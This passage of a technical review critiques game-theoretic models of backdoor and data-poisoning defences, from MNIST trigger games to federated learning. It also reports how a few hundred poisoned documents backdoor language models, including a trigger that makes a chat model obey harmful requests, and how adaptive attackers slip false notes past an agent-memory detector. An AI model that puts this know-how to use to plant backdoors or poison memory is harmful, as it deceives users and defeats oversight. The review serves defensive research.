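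This cannot explain the low maximum, though. Kallas and colleagues find consistently high payoffs at the strongest test trigger when cleaning is light. Those models passed the threshold, so their backdoors were weak even though the attacker used the strongest trigger on the grid.

The attack on which the game is based did far better in 2019 tests by Barni and colleagues. They trained with a ramp of height 30 on the 0–255 brightness scale, and varied the target digit (four values), the poisoning ratio (three) and the strength of the test trigger (four). The 48 success rates, which exclude the target class, range from 23% to 99%. At a poisoning ratio of 0.4, they were between 69% and 91% when the test trigger had the same height as the training trigger, and between 90% and 99% when the test trigger had a height of 80. Clean accuracy stayed above 97%.

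The lowest of the 48 rates is above the 22% limit, so without cleaning, all of these attacks would have earned the attacker nothing under the rules of the 2024 game. On traffic signs, where the attack is harder, Barni and colleagues measured rates from 26% to 93% on the seven classes of sign that were easiest to attack. Attackers who can change labels need to poison less data. Guo and colleagues report success above 99% on MNIST with a tenth of the training data poisoned.

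It is unclear why the 2024 backdoors were so much weaker. The 2019 and 2024 experiments used different networks and applied the trigger differently. Kallas and colleagues use one symbol, Δ, for both the height of the pattern and its blending weight. If their software used the same number for both, a setting of 0.1 would produce a ramp with a maximum height of only 0.01, compared with about 0.12 in the 2019 experiments. Kallas and colleagues do not report the highest ASR they found without a defence, which would have shown whether the backdoor worked.

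### The minus sign and the missing code

Several equilibrium tables give the attacker's payoff as a negative number, such as −0.1049. That payoff can never be negative, so the printed number must be the defender's. The slip affects the interpretation in at least one place, where Kallas and colleagues say that a utility of −0.1047 slightly favours the defender, when it means that the defender loses 0.1047.

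The code would show how Kallas and colleagues calculated the ASR, but the paper lists code availability as "Not applicable". All the results come from one dataset, MNIST. They say the framework transfers easily to other data. That is true of the method of solving the game, but it gives no reason to expect the same equilibria. They leave tests on larger datasets and models to future work.

### Does a stronger training trigger make a stronger attack?

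The attacker's dilemma assumes that a stronger training trigger helps the attack and that its drawback is being easier to detect. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) shows that too strong a trigger can weaken the attack even if nobody is looking for it.

They study a learner simple enough to analyse exactly. The data form two classes with Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions centred on μ and −μ. The attacker takes some examples from one class, adds a trigger of strength s in a direction v, and flips their labels. These poisoned examples make up a share φ of the whole training set. The learner finds weights θ and classifies an input x by the sign of θ·x, a weighted sum of its features. At test time the trigger has a fixed strength, like a sticker of a given size on a stop sign, so the attacker can vary only the training strength s.

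The test trigger shifts an input's score by its own strength times θ·v, so the attack depends on how strongly the learned weights respond to the trigger. For a learner that minimises squared error, and a trigger unrelated to the difference between the classes, Flynn and colleagues derive

θ·v ≈ A·s / (B + C·s²)

where A, B and C are positive numbers that depend on the data and on φ. The response grows at first, reaches its maximum at s = √(B/C), and then shrinks. The learner only has to give the poisoned examples the right score, and the trigger contributes s times θ·v to that score. If s is huge, a tiny response is enough. A trigger of normal strength at test time then hardly moves the score.

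Clean accuracy rises with the trigger strength s. An example with a faint trigger looks like an ordinary member of its original class with the wrong label, so it pulls the classifier in the wrong direction. An example with a strong trigger is easy to tell apart from clean data, so the classifier can fit it without distorting how it classifies clean data. Flynn and colleagues prove that this gain requires limited data relative to the number of features. With unlimited data, their formula gives the same clean accuracy at all high strengths.

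The experiments tested the theory on about 9,600 training photographs of aeroplanes and cars from CIFAR-10, a standard image collection. They poisoned 5% of the data with a 2×2-pixel patch in one corner and tried 20 training strengths between 0 and 1.5, with the test strength fixed at 0.5. Over 25 runs, as training strength increased, clean accuracy rose and the attack success rate peaked and then fell for both a linear classifier and ResNet-18, a common deep network. The proofs do not cover deep networks, so the ResNet-18 result is the better evidence that the effect matters in practice.

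Earlier theory seems to reach the opposite conclusion because it uses the same trigger in training and at test time, whereas Flynn and colleagues hold the test strength fixed. Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, conclude that a larger trigger always makes the attack more successful. In their MNIST experiment, raising the brightness of a corner patch from 3 to 30 on the 0–255 scale increased backdoor accuracy from 91% to 99%. If the test strength in the formula by Flynn and colleagues also equals the training strength s, the shift in the score becomes A·s² / (B + C·s²), which keeps rising with s.

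Both also find that the best trigger lies along a direction in which clean data vary little. Wang and colleagues prove that an arbitrarily small trigger is enough if the data do not vary at all in that direction. This fits the choice of a ramp for MNIST, whose images have a nearly uniform dark background.

The attacker chooses the trigger's strength in both training and testing. The formula suggests training at some intermediate strength and testing with the strongest trigger allowed. In the maximum-control equilibria, the attacker does roughly the opposite, usually training at 0.5 and often testing with a faint trigger. This makes sense for avoiding rejection but exploits a backdoor poorly. Moderate training strengths elsewhere, as in the intermediate-control game with the sinusoid, need not be a sign of stealth, since an attacker unconcerned about detection might also choose them.

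The theory also predicts that, when both give the defender the same estimate, marking many images faintly teaches the model the trigger better than marking a few boldly if s is near its peak, and about equally well if s is far below it. For small shares of poisoned data, A and C both grow in proportion to φ. If the attacker keeps φ·s constant, the numerator therefore stays about the same while the term C·s² grows with s.

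These results come from attacks that change labels and add the trigger to the image, whereas the game uses correct labels and blending. The reason for the peak should apply to the game too, because a correctly labelled 3 is already easy to classify, so the network has even less need to learn the trigger. Finding the position of the peak would require an experiment.

### A share or a number of poisoned examples?

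Kallas and colleagues conclude that access to more of the training data helps the attacker. In theoretical work, however, Flynn and colleagues find that poisoning a larger share of the data strengthens the response to the trigger when the trigger is faint, but can weaken it when the trigger is strong. In their model and in Wang and colleagues' model, more poison also worsens performance on clean data.

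A more basic problem is that the share may be the wrong quantity to measure. Souly and colleagues designed their experiments to test this. Their gibberish backdoor in language models took more than 100 poisoned documents but no more than 250 at any model size. Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, the trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens (word fragments). Larger models received proportionally more training text, about 20 tokens per parameter. The researchers trained four sizes of model with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the usual amount of text. With three runs per combination, this made 72 models.

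Success was measured by how much the trigger increased perplexity, which is how unpredictable text is. An increase of 50 meant visibly degraded text. With 250 or 500 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text, more than 20 times their share of the largest model's, yet they worked equally well on both.

Souly and colleagues got similar results in further experiments. In one, they resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on. In another, they fine-tuned a chat model to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number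 of poisoned examples needed.

Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted in initial training survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. The behaviours were simple, and the attacker wrote both the trigger and the desired response, which is closer to a changed-label attack than to a clean-label one. The linear theory does not reproduce their result, because in its formula the response to the trigger shrinks towards zero as the poisoned share does. The theory is therefore a better guide to trigger strength than to how much poison it takes to backdoor a large network.

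Within the 2024 game, the distinction between the ratio and the number of poisoned images makes no difference, because the training set has 6,131 images of the digit 3 and a ratio of 0.2 always means about 1,226 poisoned images. It matters when someone applies the equilibrium to a larger dataset. In a class of a million images, a ratio of 0.2 means 200,000 poisoned images, and the lowest ratio on the grid, 0.05, means 50,000. If about 1,226 were enough, the ratio would be about 0.0012, and the grid would leave out the attacks that a sensible attacker would consider.

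A larger training set also makes the trigger harder for the defender to detect. With a training strength of 0.2, the trigger has a weight of 0.04 in the defender's estimate on MNIST. If the same 1,226 poisoned images were among a million, the weight would fall to about 0.00025, and the attacker would get the same backdoor with practically no exposure. A defender who knows the clean average and subtracts it would do better, but would still find detection harder as the dataset grows. For a fixed number of poisoned images, the trigger's contribution to an average over N images is proportional to 1/N, while the random variation in that average is proportional to 1/√N, so four times as much data halves the signal-to-noise ratio. A defender who reconstructs the trigger from the finished model would not have this problem, because the model would react to the trigger as strongly as before.

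An attacker who chooses a number of documents would also have a simpler decision. If success jumps somewhere between 100 and 250 documents and then levels off, adding more poison takes more effort and raises the risk of detection with little benefit. The attacker would plant slightly more documents than the jump requires, to allow for those that a filter removes.

### What survives, and what needs new measurements

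None of these findings affects the method, because the minimax theorem and the linear programme work for any finite table of payoffs. The attacker's dilemma also has support from outside the game. Lukas and Kerschbaum varied the number of poisoned images in CIFAR-10 and the much larger ImageNet collection. They found that attackers who poisoned too many images were easier to detect, while those who poisoned too few left a backdoor that the defender could easily repair. With trusted images amounting to 1% of the data for CIFAR-10 and 2.5% for ImageNet, their defences stopped every data-poisoning attack they tested and lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points.

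Model size also affected what the defender could learn. On larger models, reconstruction methods usually detected the backdoor but often failed to recover the exact trigger. On smaller ones, Neural Cleanse often missed the attack but could recover the trigger accurately when it detected one. A formula based only on poisoning ratio and training strength cannot account for these differences.

The payoffs need replacing, as do the equilibrium probabilities, the comparison between ramp and sinusoid, and the estimated penalty for guessing the wrong trigger. All of these depend on differences of one or two hundredths above a floor of 0.10, or on which models fell below the threshold.

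The first correction is to recalculate the ASR without real 3s and apply the threshold to benign images alone, which requires no new training for anyone who still has the networks. The table should also include an unpoisoned network and a cleaning strength of zero, which are both missing from the grid. The unpoisoned network would reveal any floor in the ASR, and the zero setting would show how well the backdoor works without a defense.

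Starting from scratch would also be manageable, since one trigger pattern needs only 154 trained networks, or 1,540 with ten runs of each. A researcher could test whether the share or the number of poisoned images matters for a clean-label attack by putting the same 600 poisoned 3s into training sets with 1,500, 3,000 and 6,000 images of that digit, scaling the other classes to match. If the success rate stayed the same, the game should define the attacker's setting as the number of poisoned images rather than their share.

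## Games in which the defender filters individual examples by a threshold

Kallas and colleagues' rejection threshold, CDA_inf, applies to a whole model, which the defender either deploys or rejects. Many defenders instead score each example for how abnormal it looks and discard those beyond a threshold.

Discarding examples always removes some clean data, because clean examples can look unusual too. The games below penalize the defender for this loss, so a defender who discarded everything would do badly. The 2024 game, by contrast, does not penalize the defender for rejecting a model.

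None of these games is about backdoors in the strict sense. *Mixed Strategy Game Model Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Ou and Samavi, 2019) and *Interactive Trimming against Evasive Online Data Manipulation Attacks* (Fu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) study attackers who want to reduce the overall accuracy of a model or a statistic. *MEMSAD* (Gowda, 2026) studies false entries in an AI agent's memory. One of its attacks uses a trigger phrase, much as a backdoor does, but the attacker does not alter the training data.

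### How far out to place the poison

In Ou and Samavi's game, the defender finds the centre of each class and discards every example farther than a radius θ from it. The attacker adds N poisoned examples and chooses their distances from the centre. Neither side sees the other's choice.

A poisoned example at distance r survives if r is at most θ. It then does an amount of harm E(r), which grows with r. The filter also removes honest examples, at a cost Γ(θ) that grows as the radius shrinks. The payoffs are

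u_A = (sum of E(r) over the surviving poisoned examples) + Γ(θ)

u_D = −u_A

Adding Γ to the attacker's payoff assumes that the attacker benefits whenever the filter removes honest data. This is true of an attacker who wants low accuracy, but not of a backdoor attacker, who needs the model to stay accurate. Ou's master's thesis, *Game Theoretic Analysis of Defence Algorithms Against Data Poisoning Attack* (2020), extends the game and gives another reason for leaving backdoors out. The defender may not know what a backdoor attacker is aiming for and would have to guess, in which case the game may not be zero-sum.

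### Why neither side can settle on one radius

If the attacker knows the radius θ, their best reply is to put all N poisoned examples just inside it, where they do the most harm without being filtered out. The defender's best reply to poison at distance r is a radius slightly smaller than r, which removes all the poison and only a few more clean examples. The attacker then moves the poison inwards, and the defender shrinks the radius again.

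The attacker and defender do not keep moving inward all the way to the centre. Let T_a be the distance below which poison does no harm, and T_d the radius below which tightening the filter further hurts the defender more than it helps. If T_d is larger than T_a, the defender stops tightening while the poison is still harmful. A filter that catches no poison only discards good data, so the defender's best reply is then to remove the filter. The attacker responds by moving the poison out to the edge of the data, and the cycle repeats, so no pair of fixed choices is stable.

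T_a cannot be larger than T_d, because an attacker has no reason to place harmless poison, so the defender has no reason to tighten the filter below T_a. The remaining case is that T_a and T_d are equal. The filter is then set exactly where poison stops being harmful, and neither side has a reason to change its strategy.

Ou and Samavi call it very uncommon for a single fixed threshold to be the best defence, but Ou's later results suggest otherwise. A single fixed threshold was best in 4 of the 10 combinations of filter and dataset solved in Ou's thesis. All four used filters that measure abnormality by something other than plain distance from the centre.

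According to Ou and Samavi, an equilibrium in mixed strategies always exists. Because the payoff jumps when poison crosses the filter's threshold, they rely on a 1999 theorem by Reny, which requires that each player can protect their payoff against a small change by the other. The attacker can do this by moving the poison slightly inwards, and the defender by tightening the filter slightly.

### Computing the mixed defence

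A small example with invented numbers shows how the defender should randomize. Suppose poison that survives the filter lowers accuracy by 12 points if it is placed far out and by 6 points if it is placed close in. A loose filter lowers accuracy by 1 point because it removes some honest data, and a tight one lowers it by 3. The table shows the attacker's payoffs.

| | Loose filter | Tight filter |
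|---|---|---|
| Poison far out | 12 + 1 = 13 | 0 + 3 = 3 |
| Poison close in | 6 + 1 = 7 | 6 + 3 = 9 |

A defender could lose 13 points by always using the loose filter, or 9 by always using the tight one. If the defender uses the loose filter with probability q, the attacker expects to gain 3 + 10q points by placing poison far out and 9 − 2q by placing it close in. These are equal at q = 0.5, where the defender loses 8 points on average whatever the attacker does.

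At q = 0.5, distant poison survives half the time and does 12 points of harm when it survives, while close poison always survives and does 6, so both average 6 points. Ou and Samavi prove that, in general, the chance that poison survives multiplied by the harm it does must be the same at every radius the defender uses. If this product were lower at some radius, the defender could loosen the filter there and keep more honest data at no risk.

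Their algorithm starts with a fixed number of radii and calculates the probabilities from this rule. It then works out the defender's expected loss,

N · E(smallest radius) + average Γ,

and shifts the radii in small steps to reduce it. The first term uses the smallest radius because poison there always survives, and by the rule it does as well there as at any other radius in use. In the example, the loss is 6 + 2 = 8.

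### What the filter experiments found

Ou and Samavi tested the method on Spambase, a collection of 4,601 emails labelled as spam or not. They trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier, on 3,220 of the emails and let the attacker control 20% of the training data. They estimated E and Γ from earlier runs with fixed filters.

Their best defence chose among three filters with a probability of about one third each. The filters removed 5.8%, 9.4% and 16.3% of the data. Accuracy under the best attack was 86.1%, compared with 85.6% for a mixture of two filters. Ou reports that the best fixed filter removed 20% of the data and gave 84.8%. The three-filter defence was more accurate and also kept more good data, since it removed only about 10.5% of the data on average.

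The gain of 1.3 percentage points is about 18 of the 1,381 test emails, which isn't much evidence from one dataset. The published probabilities are also hard to reconcile with the balance rule. In the two-filter mixture, the defender uses the 5.8% filter with probability 0.512, so poison just inside the 15.7% filter should do 51% as much harm as poison just inside the 5.8% filter. By the same reasoning, poison just inside the 16.3% filter in the three-filter mixture should do 33% as much. The harm could hardly fall by a third between 15.7% and 16.3%, so at least one of the mixtures is probably not an equilibrium strategy.

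### Trimming data that arrive in rounds

Many systems collect data continuously, so an attacker can see how the defender filtered the last batch and adjust. Fu and colleagues model this as a game between an attacker and a data collector. In each round, the collector trims all values above some percentile, and the attacker knows the percentile used in the previous round.

The attacker can inject moderate values (soft) or extreme ones (hard), and the collector can trim only the most extreme values (soft) or trim enough to remove much of the honest data too (hard). In the table, soft poison lowers the collector's payoff by 2 and hard poison by 10, while soft trimming lowers it by 1 and hard trimming by 6. These numbers are invented but keep the order that Fu and colleagues assume. Each cell lists the collector's payoff first.

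| | Soft attacker | Hard attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Soft collector | −3, 2 | −11, 10 |
| Hard collector | −6, 0 | −6, 0 |

If they play only once, the attacker never does worse by playing hard. The collector expects this and trims hard, so the collector gets −6 and the attacker gets 0, although both would prefer −3 and 2. Fu and colleagues compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players who each pursue their own interest do worse than if they had cooperated. They also call the game zero-sum, but it can't be, because no outcome of a zero-sum game is better than another for both players. The payoffs don't cancel because the attacker doesn't gain what the collector loses by trimming.

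When the game has no known last round, the collector can trim lightly while the data stay reasonably good and threaten to trim heavily if they get worse. This threat would not work if the last round were known, because nothing would deter the attacker in that round, so nothing would deter them in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

In one version of this threat, which Fu and colleagues call "Tit-for-tat", the collector trims hard forever after one bad round. This is harsher than the usual strategy of that name, which copies the opponent's last move. It is also risky when the data are noisy, because an honest round can look like an attack. This can happen in some systems where each participant adds random noise to their data before sending it, to protect privacy. The collector therefore allows a margin for error, which reduces the gain from cooperating from g to g − δ per round.

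Let d be the weight a player gives to the next round compared with the present one, and p the probability that the collector fails to notice a cheating attacker. An attacker who cooperates expects (g − δ) / (1 − d) in total. One who cheats gets g per round until the collector notices, which is worth g / (1 − dp). Cooperation therefore pays if

δ < g · (d − dp) / (1 − dp)

With d = 0.9, the loss from the margin can be up to 82% of g if the collector misses half of the cheating, and up to 47% if it misses 90%. If the collector misses all of it, the attacker always cheats. The formula is only a rough guide, because Fu and colleagues average the two sides' gains to get g, then assume that each side receives that average.

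Given enough rounds, a false alarm is bound to end the cooperation. The second strategy, "Elastic", avoids this by adjusting the penalty each round. Fu and colleagues set the threshold to

(1 − k·s) · (soft threshold) + k·s · (hard threshold)

where s is a score between 0 and 1 for the data received, and k is the strength of the response. The formula makes sense only if a high score means a lot of poison.

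The paper describes the long run with equations from mechanics, treating the two players' accumulated payoffs as the positions of moving bodies. It concludes that payoffs grow at a constant rate at equilibrium and that, under the Elastic strategy, they oscillate like two weights joined by a spring. These results follow from an axiom that the game obeys the physical principle of least action, not from the usual check that neither player could gain by changing strategy. The spring result also requires subtracting the energy stored in the spring from the energy of motion, as mechanics does. The paper adds it instead, which makes the gap between the players' payoffs grow rather than oscillate.

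### How much adaptive trimming gained

Fu and colleagues trained a support vector machine on a dataset of 600 examples, with a poisoning ratio of 0.4.

| Defence | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No poison | 96.8% |
| No trimming | 95.5% |
| Fixed threshold, attacker places poison at random near the top | 95.1% |
| Fixed threshold, attacker places poison just below it | 94.9% |
| Tit-for-tat | 96.1% |
| Elastic, k = 0.1 | 95.6% |
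| Elastic, k = 0.5 | 95.7% |

The fixed thresholds did worse than no trimming. Tit-for-tat beat no trimming by 0.6 percentage points, a difference of fewer than four examples even if the test used the whole dataset. In separate clustering tests, averaged over 100 repetitions of a 20-round game, the benefits of trimming did not outweigh its drawbacks when there was very little poison. When poison made up 20% to 50% of the data, the adaptive strategies clearly beat the fixed thresholds.

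The Elastic strategy also faced an easier attacker, who follows a formula instead of choosing the best reply. With a base threshold at the 90th percentile and k = 0.5, the published formulas eventually lead the collector to trim above about the 87.3rd percentile and the attacker to place poison at about the 85.7th. With k = 0.1, the two positions are the 89.6th and 87.0th percentiles. An attacker choosing the best reply would move up to just below the threshold, as in Ou and Samavi's game. One of the fixed thresholds faced an attacker who stayed one percentile below it, so part of Elastic's advantage may come from its attacker placing poison further below the threshold.

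### A threshold for an agent's memory

Agents built on language models often keep notes from one session to the next. The memory system turns each note into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and retrieves the notes most similar to the user's query. An attacker who gets a false note into the memory can influence the answers to related queries in every later session.

A false note has to resemble users' queries, or the system will not retrieve it. Gowda's detector, MEMSAD, looks for this resemblance. It scores a new note by its similarity to recent queries, averaging the highest similarity to any one query with the mean similarity to all of them. The defender calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the scores of notes known to be good, and blocks a new note if

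score > μ + κ·σ

Ou and Samavi's filter removes examples too far from the centre, while this one blocks notes too close to the queries.

Gowda describes a leader-follower game. The defender commits to a value of κ, and the attacker, who knows κ, μ and σ, chooses which notes to inject. The defender's loss is the share of targeted queries that retrieve a false note, plus the share of good notes blocked, weighted by λ. The attacker's payoff is the share of queries that retrieve a false note multiplied by the probability that the agent then acts on it, so the game is not zero-sum.

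A defender who reveals a fixed threshold gives up the benefit of randomizing. Gowda argues for revealing one anyway because a false note with a lower score is also less likely to be retrieved, so hiding from the detector should weaken the attack. Gowda proves this for gradual changes to the numbers that represent a note, but not for every change an attacker can make to the text.

The existence result shows only that the game has an equilibrium when the defender can choose only κ, from an interval that includes its endpoints. It does not cover other kinds of detector or identify the best κ. The proof also leaves out the defender's loss from false alarms. Without that loss, the defender should choose the smallest κ allowed, because a stricter threshold never helps the attacker. When false alarms count, a best κ may not exist, because the defender's loss can jump at the point where the attack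 starts to succeed. A best κ would exist if the defender chose from a short list, as with the grid in the 2024 backdoor game.

Gowda tested the detector with κ = 2 on a memory of 1,000 invented notes. It blocked 40% of the false notes from MINJA, an attack that works through ordinary queries, and 20% of those from InjecMEM, which needs only one interaction. It blocked none from AgentPoison, the attack with a trigger phrase, until Gowda calibrated it on queries containing the trigger. It then blocked all of them, but a real defender would need to know the trigger to calibrate it this way. When the attacker knew the threshold and adapted to it, 80% to 100% of the false notes got through, and the system retrieved them no less often.

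MEMSAD, a watermark on legitimate notes and a topic check together blocked every false note in the main tests without a false alarm. Much of this result comes from the watermark, which Gowda warns fails when the agent stores notes automatically, as it does in the MINJA attack. Against MINJA, MEMSAD alone blocked 40% of the false notes and the topic check 7%, so without the watermark the two could have blocked at most 47%, yet the paper credits MEMSAD with the perfect result.

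### What each threshold costs in good data

In tests on a smaller memory of 200 notes, Gowda varied κ:

| κ | Good notes blocked | MINJA notes blocked | InjecMEM notes blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10% | 100% | 80% |
| 1.5 | 5% | 100% | 60% |
| 2.0 | 0% | 100% | 40% |
| 2.5 | 0% | 100% | 20% |
| 3.0 | 0% | 80% | 0% |

The downside of setting κ to 2 depends heavily on the calibration queries. No downside is apparent here, but in another test with the same κ, the detector blocked 9% to 14% of good notes when the calibration queries matched the memory's subject, 37% when half of them did, and 97% when they came from a different subject.

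Ou measured what a defender loses by filtering training data when the defender has some clean data from before the attack. The table compares the best mixture of filters with the best fixed filter. The digits are 1s and 7s from MNIST. The "fitted" filter follows the shape of the data instead of using the same radius in every direction.

| Filter and data | Good data lost, mixture | Good data lost, fixed | Accuracy, mixture | Accuracy, fixed |
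|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, Spambase | 0.89% | 8.7% | 82.7% | 83.5% |
| Distance, digits | 10.6% | 0.02% | 92.8% | 91.5% |
| Fitted, Spambase | 5.0% | 8.7% | 87.3% | 88.8% |
| Fitted, digits | 14.6% | 19.9% | 98.9% | 99.5% |

Ou counts each percent of lost good data as 0.2 points of accuracy and reports that the mixture scores higher in all four comparisons. In three of them, the mixture is less accurate and scores higher only because it keeps more data. With the distance filter on Spambase, it scores higher only if each percent of lost good data counts as more than about 0.1 points.

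Two of the mixture's reported wins over the fixed defence do not follow from the published figures. For the fitted filter on Spambase, the fixed defence should score 88.8 − 0.2 × 8.7 ≈ 87.1, but the thesis gives 86.2. For the distance filter on digits, the mixture should score 90.7, but the thesis gives 91.8. With the recalculated scores, the fixed defence scores higher in both cases. The percentages of lost data may be misprints.

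Adaptive trimming can discard more good data than a fixed threshold. When Fu and colleagues' Elastic formulas settle at the 87.3rd percentile, all the poison lies below the threshold, so the 12.7% of values that the collector trims in each round are all honest. A fixed threshold at the 90th percentile would trim 10%. Their measure of the collector's loss doesn't count these discarded honest values. It measures how far the poison is from the collector's soft threshold before the two sides settle, and for k = 0.5 it falls from 0.61% per round over 5 rounds to 0.06% over 50. The total is about 3 percentage points in both cases, so the per-round figure falls only because a one-off loss is averaged over more rounds.

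Removing clean training data also raises the share of poison in what remains. If a fifth of the data is poison and the filter removes another fifth, all of it clean, that share rises from 20% to 25%. Apart from this effect, losing a few ordinary training examples may hardly matter, because others resemble them. But a note in an agent's memory may have no substitute. If the detector blocks the only record of a user's allergy, the agent will not have that information in the next session.

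## Games played over many training rounds

Federated learning trains one model on data that stay with their owners, such as phones or hospitals. A server sends the current model to a group of these owners, called clients. Each client trains it further on its own data and returns an update, which is the change in the model's parameters. The server averages the updates, applies the result to the model and starts the next round.

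In federated learning, the server sees only the updates that clients send, not their training data. This protects privacy but also helps a backdoor attacker, because a client can poison its own data or tamper with its update. The defender in Kallas and colleagues' game estimates the trigger by averaging the training images, which a federated server doesn't have.

### What the rounds add

After each round, the attacker receives the new model and can test whether the backdoor works, then change the poisoning ratio or the trigger. The server can compare a client's latest update with its earlier ones. Neither is possible in the 2024 game, where each side chooses once.

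Timing matters too, because honest updates can gradually overwrite a backdoor. *SoK: Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026) reviews 19 studies of attacks that use several clients. In one study, 120 honest rounds after the attackers stopped, the attack success rate was 99.5% on MNIST, 79.5% on CIFAR-10 and 57.8% on German traffic signs. Twelve of the 19 did not measure this kind of persistence. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), a survey, describes attackers who wait until late in training, when honest updates change the model very little. It also reports that a fixed trigger often fails as the shared model changes. *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (2025) concludes that checking each round separately is not enough against clients that coordinate over time.

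A game that captures all this needs a rule for how one round affects the next. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Stackelberg Game*, write one out. The state of the game is the current shared model. In each round, the attacker chooses the malicious updates, the defender chooses how to combine all the updates, and together these determine the next state. Each player maximises an expected total over H rounds,

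d·u_1 + d²·u_2 + … + d^H·u_H

where u_t is the player's payoff in round t and d is the weight of the next round relative to the present one. In such a game, an attacker may accept a poor round now for a better one later.

The game is far too large to solve exactly. Li and colleagues train a defence beforehand against simulated attackers, then adjust it during the real training, for 50 rounds on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10. They prove that their method approaches a point where small changes no longer help either player. The proof assumes that whatever helps one player hurts the other, which is natural for an attacker who wants to ruin the model but less so for one who needs it to stay accurate. In *StratFL* (2026), neither the server nor the attacker can see the other's choices, so each forms beliefs about them and revises those beliefs from round to round.

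The two best-developed games about federated backdoors are simpler than this. Both work out the best choices for one round at a time.

### FedGame: scoring the clients

*FedGame* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) scores each client in every round and weights clients by their scores. The attacker controls some of the clients and, in each round, chooses a trigger and a ratio r_i for each of these clients. The client copies a fraction r_i of its training examples, puts the trigger in the copies, labels them with the target class, and adds them to its training data. This is a changed-label attack, and nobody can inspect the labels because the data never leave the client.

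The server does not know which clients the attacker controls. It has a small set of clean images, which may come from a different subject altogether, and it proceeds in three steps:

1. It averages all the updates equally to build a trial model, which is likely to contain the backdoor if there is one.
2. It reconstructs a trigger and a target class from the trial model. Jia and colleagues use Neural Cleanse for this by default.
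3. It adds the reconstructed trigger to its clean images and runs each client's model on them. A client's score, p_i, is 1 minus the share of these images that its model assigns to the reconstructed target class.

The server then discards the trial model and updates the real one:

new model = old model + η · (p_1·g_1 + … + p_n·g_n) / (p_1 + … + p_n)

where g_i is client i's update and η is the size of the step. Suppose that six of ten clients are compromised and score 0.1, while the four honest ones score 0.95. The compromised clients then have a combined weight of 0.6 / (0.6 + 3.8), or about 14%, instead of 60%.

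### The minimax objective

Jia and colleagues express the conflict in one formula, which the server tries to make small and the attacker tries to make large:

(sum of p_i over compromised clients) − (sum of p_j over honest clients) + b · (sum of r_i over compromised clients)

The server chooses the reconstructed trigger and target class, and the attacker chooses the real trigger and the ratios r_i. The constant b sets how much the attacker values additional poisoning.

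The second term penalises the server for giving honest clients low scores, but the penalty is imperfect because the formula uses raw scores while the update depends only on their relative sizes. With six compromised clients and four honest ones, halving every score from 1 to 0.5 leaves each client's weight unchanged but lowers the formula's value, excluding the last term, from 2 to 1.

Neither player can solve this problem directly, because the server doesn't know which clients are compromised and the attacker doesn't know the reconstructed trigger. The server therefore follows the three steps above, and the attacker uses the real trigger in place of the reconstructed one. Each compromised client sets aside a tenth of its data, trains a model at each ratio from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, estimates the score each model would get, and picks the ratio with the largest p_i + b·r_i. The attacker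 can also adjust the trigger's pattern, and keeps the new pattern only if this sum does not fall.

This attacker is weaker than it looks, because the formula rewards the client for poisoning whether or not the backdoor works. Suppose any ratio of 0.1 or more teaches the client's model the trigger perfectly, so that its score is 0. The sum is then b·r_i, which reaches its maximum of b at a ratio of 1. Without poisoning, the sum is just the score, which might be 0.9. If b is 1, the client poisons as much as it can and the server ignores it. If b is 0.8, the client does not attack. Jia and colleagues found that b made little difference to the ASR and explained it in much the same way: a client with a high b gets a low score, while one with a low b produces a weak backdoor. A more dangerous attacker would maximise the backdoor's effect on the shared model after the weighting.

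Jia and colleagues leave the attacker's long-term goals for later work. Their game is therefore a series of one-round games, linked only by the model passed from each round to the next.

### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem compares the model trained under attack with the model that the same defence would have produced without one. It limits the distance between their parameters. The proof shows that

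distance after the next round ≤ A · (distance now) + B

with

A = √(1 − ημ + 2ηγ + η²L² + 2η²Lγ)

B = √(2ηγ(1 + ηL + 2ηγ)) + 2ηrM

μ measures how strongly the training loss curves upwards, L limits how fast its gradient can change, and M limits how large the gradient can be. The compromised clients' poisoning ratios never add up to more than r. If each ratio is multiplied by the client's weight and by M, the sum never exceeds γ. If μ is greater than 2γ and η is below (μ − 2γ) / (L² + 2Lγ), then A is less than 1. Each round then shrinks the old distance and adds at most B, so in the long run the distance is at most B / (1 − A). For example, if A = 0.9 and B = 0.01, the long-run distance is at most 0.1.

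The theorem's main assumption is that the loss is strongly convex, or roughly, shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Neural networks do not have such a loss, so the theorem does not cover the networks in the experiments.

Another assumption is that the attack changes no client's weight by more than a factor of 1 ± r. But the defence works by changing weights, which can require a large r. If ten clients start with a weight of 0.1 each and the server shuts out six, the weight of each remaining client rises to 0.25, which the assumption allows only if r is at least 1.5. A large r makes B large, so the guarantee is loosest when the defence works as intended.

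The proof also does not rely on the players optimising, so it holds for any way of weighting clients that meets the conditions. A small distance between two models does not rule out a backdoor, since editing a few neurons can be enough to implant one.

### What FedGame achieved in 2023

Jia and colleagues trained models with ten clients over 200 rounds, with six of the clients compromised. In the scaling attack, a compromised client multiplies its update so that it survives the averaging. In the distributed backdoor attack (DBA), each compromised client trains on a different piece of the trigger. FLTrust, an earlier defence, trusts clients whose updates resemble one that the server computes from its own clean data. These are the results on CIFAR-10 with the data spread evenly over the clients:

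| Attack | Measure | Plain averaging | FLTrust | FedGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling | ASR | 99.8% | 99.5% | 8.9% |
| Scaling | Clean accuracy | 80.5% | 75.7% | 74.8% |
| DBA | ASR | 93.4% | 66.6% | 8.8% |
| DBA | Clean accuracy | 80.9% | 75.2% | 73.2% |

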